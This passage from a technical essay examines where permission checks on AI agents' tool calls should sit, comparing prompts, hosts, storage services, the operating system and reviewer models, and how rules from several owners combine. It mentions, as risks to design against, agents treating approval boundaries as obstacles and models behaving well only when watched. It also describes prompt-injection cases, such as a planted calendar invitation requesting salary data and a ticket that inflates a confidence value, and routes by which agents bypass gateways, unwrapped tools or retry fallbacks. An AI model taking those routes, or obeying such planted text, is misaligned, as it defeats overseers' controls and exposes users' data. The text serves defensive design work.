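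This rules out the model that proposes the call. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) explains that a safety rule in the prompt relies on the model to police itself while it reads text from strangers. *aiAuthZ* (2026) extends the point to the whole agent process, since an attacker who compromises the process also compromises any permission system inside it. A planted sentence doesn't compromise a process by itself, but it could lead an agent with shell access to edit the host's settings. Codex and Claude Code protect their settings files for this reason.

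The model can still influence any check, because the check has to examine a call that the model wrote. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program for running agents under a host's control, and one of its examples has this weakness. The host allows the agent to reply to a customer only if the call's `confidence` value is at least 0.9. The host sets the threshold, but the model supplies the confidence value, so a customer could write a support ticket that leads the model to enter 0.95.

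The requirement still holds if it also covers the facts a rule relies on. For each value in a rule, the designer can ask who can write it. ScopeGate's payout rule passes this test because the operator supplies the list of verified accounts, so a false account number from the model won't match any of them. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, the platform attaches the agent's identity to each call, outside the arguments. If identity were an argument, an agent could claim to be another agent and escape the narrower policy written for it.

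### In possession of the facts

A check compares a call with some fact, such as what the user asked for or whether a backup exists. The component that has the fact should own the check, because a component without it has to guess or refuse every call. The host has the user's request, and the storage service has the file versions and retention periods.

Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar assistant. The user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. If the agent proposes that email, the possible decisions depend on where the check runs:

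| Where the check runs | What it has | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The tool name and arguments | It can block the email, but has no record that the address came from an invitation |
| In a wrapper around the email tool | The recipient | It can forbid outside recipients, but can't separate this email from one the user requested |
| At the email service's gateway | A valid token and an outside address | It can block all outside email or none |
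| In the software that coordinates the task | The request and the source of each value | It can refuse this email and allow a requested one |

Only the coordinating software can make the right decision, but if a message bypasses that software, only the email service can stop it. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off in which checks near the resource have more power to block but less context than checks near the model.

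A developer could instead leave the check where it is and send it the fact it lacks. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes doing this with the user's intent. A layer in front of the existing access controls turns the user's request into a certificate for the task, then derives a session policy that can only narrow the existing permissions.

This works better for the state of a service than for the user's intent. A storage service can report in two fields that 31 files are recoverable until 4 January. To send the user's intent in the other direction, someone first has to reduce a sentence to fields. If the certificate records "old" as "last modified before 2026" and the user meant something else, every later check will enforce the mistake. Such certificates also have no standard format. In the three architectures that Surapani and colleagues compared, components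 passed each other a credential but not the task it was for.

### On every route to the effect

A framework's check on calls to `delete_files` doesn't cover other ways the agent might be able to delete a file, such as a shell command, a script or a second credential that it finds on the disk. To prevent a deletion reliably, a check has to cover every route to it. All of these routes go through the storage service for a cloud file and the operating system for a local one.

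*ZeroGate* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions quickly, lists routes that a check has to cover, including retries, alternate credentials, shell subprocesses and background workers. *aiAuthZ* describes tests in which two agent programs kept their built-in shell, file and web tools alongside an external gateway. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action, so the gateway never received the call.

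A wrapper around each tool has a similar weakness. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) warns that if a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool's actions run unchecked. The operating system can prevent some of these unchecked actions by allowing the agent's process to connect only to the gate over the network, but files and shared memory need separate limits.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes the best-known argument for putting a function at the ends of a system. Its main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can check each packet, but a disk fault or a software bug could still damage the file before or after transmission. The copying program therefore has to compare a checksum of the finished copy with the original's. Once it does, a more reliable network reduces retries but doesn't affect whether the final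 copy is correct.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at MIT, where programmers relied on a network that checked data on every link between gateways. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data in its own memory. The link checks couldn't detect this, and the fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files. An agent framework's check is limited in the same way as a link check, because it covers only what passes through the framework.

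But the end-to-end argument doesn't give every check to the service. Checks depend on what the application knows at its end points, and a deletion has two. The user's side knows the purpose of the deletion, and the storage system has the files. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule", and warn that identifying the ends takes care. Their example of duplicate messages shows why both ends matter. A network can discard duplicates that it created, but if an application sends a request twice, the two copies look like different messages to the network. Similarly, a payment service can't tell an agent's accidental second payment from a deliberate one unless the host supplies an idempotency key.

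The paper also allows for checks that don't depend on the application. Applications should encrypt their own messages, but a network might also encrypt all traffic to keep a misbehaving program from exposing data. Saltzer and colleagues treat these as separate requirements that need separate mechanisms. Moors, in *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*, makes trust an explicit criterion for where a function belongs. For agents, this supports having the service and the operating system own the outer limits, which must hold even if the host misbehaves. The user's side still has to determine what the user wanted.

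An approval step at one layer can also reopen a route that another layer has closed. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested a coding agent whose sandbox had no network access. The agent had to upload a status report, so a program on the host sent approved requests on its behalf. That program checked the destination but not the contents, so when an injected instruction added a secret to a request for the approved service, the program sent it. The tests were small and used a single model, but the failure didn't depend on the model's quality.

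### Able to decide well at speed

Frequent checks need an owner that stays accurate at high volume. Agents can propose calls faster than anyone can read them, and reviewers may become less accurate as the calls add up. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers caught a much smaller share of the commands late in long sessions.

Ordinary code meets this requirement most easily. According to Surapani and colleagues, a firewall checks a fixed rule in microseconds, while a full check of a call's task, delegation and data sources may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, full checks on 200 calls would add 20 seconds to a task. A person who spent ten seconds reviewing each call would need about 33 minutes.

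A fast decision can still be a bad one. Code can compare a date with a limit almost instantly, but it can't determine whether the user meant that date. Developers who need checks to be fast may also take shortcuts, such as skipping the check for minor calls, reusing an earlier decision or checking calls in batches. Surapani and colleagues warn that each shortcut leaves an opening for an attacker, and that an attacker could also overload a slow check by inducing many borderline calls.

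These problems are a reason to divide decisions by risk, so that few of them go to slow owners. Surapani and colleagues recommend narrow credentials and logging for low-risk reads, a check at the server for medium-risk operations, and a person's approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. In the cleanup task, this division could still produce 31 approval prompts unless the person approves the whole list at once.

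### Agreement on scope and conflict over intent

The four requirements mostly support the same design for scope checks. An administrator lists the permitted folders in a place the agent can't edit, and the storage service or the operating system enforces the list. Every request includes the path, all routes pass through the check, and code can run the check however fast requests arrive. A limit for a single task is harder to enforce because the service doesn't have the user's instructions. The host can help by using a credential that covers only one folder.

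The service is also the best layer to check whether an action can be undone, because it has the retention records, can check them quickly, and handles every request for its data. An attacker's text can't easily change the result unless the agent's account can also delete the backups.

No candidate meets all four requirements for checking intent. The user knows what the request meant but can't answer hundreds of approval prompts carefully. The host has the user's request, but some routes bypass the host. The service is on every route but doesn't receive the request. Ordinary code can't interpret the request, wherever it runs. A model can interpret it and keep up with the calls, so it is a tempting choice despite its exposure to planted text.

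### The model as the eventual owner

Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents such as Codex will one day be trustworthy enough to have "the same level of permissions as employees". They place this in the far future, which they say in a footnote could mean as soon as late 2026. They want the agents themselves to have common sense and resist attacks, so that the safeguards depend less on a separate reviewer.

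An employer doesn't approve each file that an experienced employee deletes, because the employee understands the job and is hard to trick. If a model met the same standard, approval prompts would mostly waste time. Recent results make that more plausible than it was a year or two ago. In Trajectory Labs' tests, planted instructions succeeded in an average of 0.09 percent of attempts against three Claude models running without a reviewer. Auto mode's reviewer also caught far more of the planted commands than the human testers did.

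Low failure rates aren't guarantees, an objection Trębacz and colleagues accept for their own reviewer. Good test results would be especially weak evidence about a model that hides its intentions, because it might behave well only when it expected to be checked.

OpenAI trains the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, so Trębacz and colleagues give the approval decision to a separate model call. Surapani and colleagues argue more broadly that the authorization boundary should be outside the component that training optimizes, because training optimizes a measurable stand-in for what the designers want.

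The comparison with employees is also weaker than it looks, because companies limit what even trusted employees can do. An accountant may need a second signature for a large payment, and a developer may have no access to the payroll. An agent with an employee's permissions would still face those limits, because the bank and the payroll system enforce them. Copies of a model also share weaknesses in a way that employees don't, so a sentence that fools one copy may fool thousands.

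As of late 2026, the leading coding agents still have sandboxes, rules and reviewers around them. The argument for having the model own a check is strongest for intent, where every other layer lacks something important. It is much weaker for scope, because a list of permitted folders takes little effort and still works when the model is wrong.

### How rules from several owners combine

If several parties own parts of a check, their rules will sometimes conflict. Suppose an administrator forbids changes to the contracts, and a user allows edits anywhere in the shared folder. In Claude Code's notation, these rules are:

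```text
Administrator: deny   Edit(//shared/contracts/**)
User:          allow  Edit(//shared/**)
```

The edit to a contract matches both rules, and Claude Code denies it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* states that deny rules take precedence over ask rules, which take precedence over allow rules. If any level denies a tool, no other level can allow it.

Claude Code merges permission rules from administrators, projects and users, whereas for most other settings an administrator's value replaces a project's, which replaces a user's. An administrator can therefore limit what the agent may do, and nobody else can loosen that limit, though a user can tighten it. If a user denies access to a private folder, it stays blocked even if the project's rules allow access. However, an administrator can make Claude Code ignore everyone else's permission rules, including users' denials.

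Developers can add a hook, which is their own code that runs before a call. According to Anthropic, a hook can deny a call in any mode, but its approval can't override a deny or ask rule. OpenAI's Codex also gives denied domains precedence over allowed ones, and an administrator's policy for the reviewer model takes precedence over a user's.

Millstone and colleagues, who work at the software company Redpanda, express this kind of combination mathematically. Their gate has three possible results, in order from most to least restrictive:

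deny < defer < permit

The gate denies every call by default, and only the data owner can write a rule that permits one. An agent's builder can add rules, but only ones that make the result more restrictive. If several rules match, the gate applies the most restrictive result, so their order doesn't matter. A "defer" result holds the call for a decision outside the agent. If no decision arrives, the call expires and the gate denies it. An approver can release a held call but can't reverse the data owner's denial.

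The researchers tested a simplified version with four models on simulated business systems. Their policy also removed protected fields from results before the agent received them. The share of trials in which protected data leaked or a forbidden change went through fell from 57.6 to 0.2 percent. Agents fulfilled 60.9 percent of requests, down from 79.1, but the share they completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points. The tests didn't cover the production system's approval process, so they don't measure how well people decide on calls held for approval.

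Agentao, the program by Jin and colleagues, also has three outcomes: allow, prompt and deny. But its rules have a fixed order, and the first match usually decides. In simplified form:

```python
def decide(call, mode, policy):
    if always_unsafe(call):
        return "deny"
    if mode == "read-only" and not call.read_only:
        return "deny"
    for rule in policy.deny_rules_for_this_run:
        if rule.matches(call):
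            return "deny"
    for rule in policy.host_rules + policy.mode_rules:
        if rule.matches(call):
            return rule.outcome
    return "prompt" if call.needs_confirmation else "allow"
```

The early denials protect against the worst mistakes, because no later rule can undo them. But the order of the host's own rules matters. If the host lists "allow `delete_files`" before "deny `delete_files` on `/shared/contracts`", Agentao allows the agent to delete the contracts. Deny-first evaluation would block the deletion in either order.

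A matching host rule also overrides the tool author's request for confirmation. If `delete_files` is marked by the tool's author as needing confirmation but a host rule allows the tool, Agentao runs it without asking. Claude Code, by contrast, asks before running any MCP tool that the server marks as requiring user interaction, even if an allow rule matches. That seems safer, since a false mark from the server can only add an unnecessary question, but a badly designed server could show users repeated prompts they can't switch off.

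The last line of Agentao's procedure allows a call if no rule covers it and the tool isn't marked as needing confirmation. A tool can therefore run unchecked if its developer forgets both the rule and the mark, although Jin and colleagues describe the procedure as failing closed when authority is ambiguous. They illustrate Agentao with three case studies but report no measurements, so we don't know how often this would matter in practice.

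### Three test cases

The four requirements lead to different owners in three difficult situations:

| Requirement | Overnight run | Stranger's tool server | Program with 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the attacker's reach | Rules that somebody fixed before the run | The host, not the tool server | A broker outside the program's sandbox |
| Has the facts | The user, who is asleep | The tool server, for what its tools do | The user for the goal, and the storage service for the files |
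| On every route | The operating system and the storage service | The operating system for a local server; nobody once data reaches a remote one | The broker, if network rules block other routes |
| Decides well at this speed | Code or a reviewer model | The user, once, at installation | Code |

### An unattended overnight run

An employee starts the cleanup task at six in the evening and goes home. At two in the morning, the agent proposes to delete the reports and email Dana, but the only person who knows what "old" means can't answer.

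Scope is easy to check overnight because the administrator's limits apply whether or not anyone is awake. When an action needs a check on intent, the host can refuse it, hold it until morning, or let a reviewer model decide. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode denies every action that would otherwise prompt for approval. OpenAI notes that Auto-review has nothing to review under Codex's `never` policy, so a team that wants a model to decide overnight has to choose a policy that can still request approval.

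The employee could avoid the problem by approving the list of 31 files before leaving. Without that approval, whether each action goes ahead should depend on whether it can be undone. If the storage service confirms that it keeps deleted files for 30 days, the deletion can go ahead and the employee can check it in the morning. The email should stay in the drafts folder, because nobody can recall it once it is sent and a delay of a few hours would do little harm.

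When a call is denied, someone or something able to respond also has to find out. In Jin and colleagues' example of a scheduled job, the host fixes the tools, the folder and a maximum number of steps in advance. The agent must end with a line in a set format that reports its result. If a denied call keeps the agent from finishing, or if the line is missing, the run fails visibly so that the scheduler can try again or alert an operator.

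A retry needs the same limits as the first attempt. If an operator sets the scheduler to restart failed jobs with all permission checks off, every denial leads to an unchecked run. *ZeroGate* warns about such fallbacks hidden in ordinary retry logic. It accepts that a company may need an emergency way to bypass the checks, but only with separate authorization, a stated scope and a record of each use.

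### A stranger's tool server

Suppose the employee installs a tool server from the internet because it can summarize reports. The server's developer knows what the tools do and whether their effects can be undone. But the developer might also be the attacker, so the host can't trust the developer's description of the tools.

Here, keeping the check out of an attacker's reach should take priority. The host can act on information from the server that calls for more caution, such as a warning that a tool is destructive, but it shouldn't relax a check because the server says it's safe to. Model Context Protocol advises developers to keep their real safety guarantees in deterministic controls. It also reports that most clients treat installation as a sign of trust and don't distinguish between servers after that, so a company's own server and a stranger's may get the same treatment.

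If the server runs on the employee's computer, the operating system can confine it to one folder and block its network access. If it runs elsewhere, the company can act only before the data leaves, because once the host has sent a report to be summarized, no layer under the company's control can stop the server from keeping a copy.

The host has to check what it sends as well as where it sends it. A rule that checks only the server's address would let through a salary file, as in the failure Singh and Srinivasa found. In their small test, a stricter rule that permitted only an exact text blocked both attacks but also rejected harmless differences in formatting. A version that ignored those differences accepted the legitimate uploads and still blocked the attacks. This works only if somebody knows the permitted text in advance, which is realistic for a status line but not for an arbitrary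 report.

If the server needs direct access to files, the storage service can reduce the damage by limiting the server's credential to reading one folder. This protects the contracts in other folders even if the host was wrong to trust the server.

### A program that makes 200 tool calls

In the last case, the model writes a program that makes 200 deletions across several folders. Asking the user about each one would take about half an hour, and the answers would probably get worse along the way. A reviewer model that took a second per call would need just over three minutes, but it could misread the request the same way 200 times. Code in the broker, which holds the credential and receives each call from the program, can check every call with little delay.

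However, a set of calls may be wrong even if each call passes the broker's checks. Each deletion could be in a permitted folder and within the date limit, but the total could differ from the 31 the user expected. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar gap for information. An agent may combine several permitted reads into something that the user had no right to learn, and the ten families of mechanisms they compared prevent this only partly or not at all.

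Counting deletions is simpler, but only if one component counts them all. *ZeroGate* points out that separate copies of a database can't enforce a shared quota. If a company runs four copies of the broker for speed and each allows 31 deletions, the program could make 124.

The best arrangement divides the work among the user, the storage service and the broker, because each has something the others lack. The storage service lists the files that match the date, the user approves the 31 names once, and every copy of the broker reads a single shared record of which deletions remain. The broker should refuse a 32nd deletion and stop the program, even if the call has the same form as the first 31.
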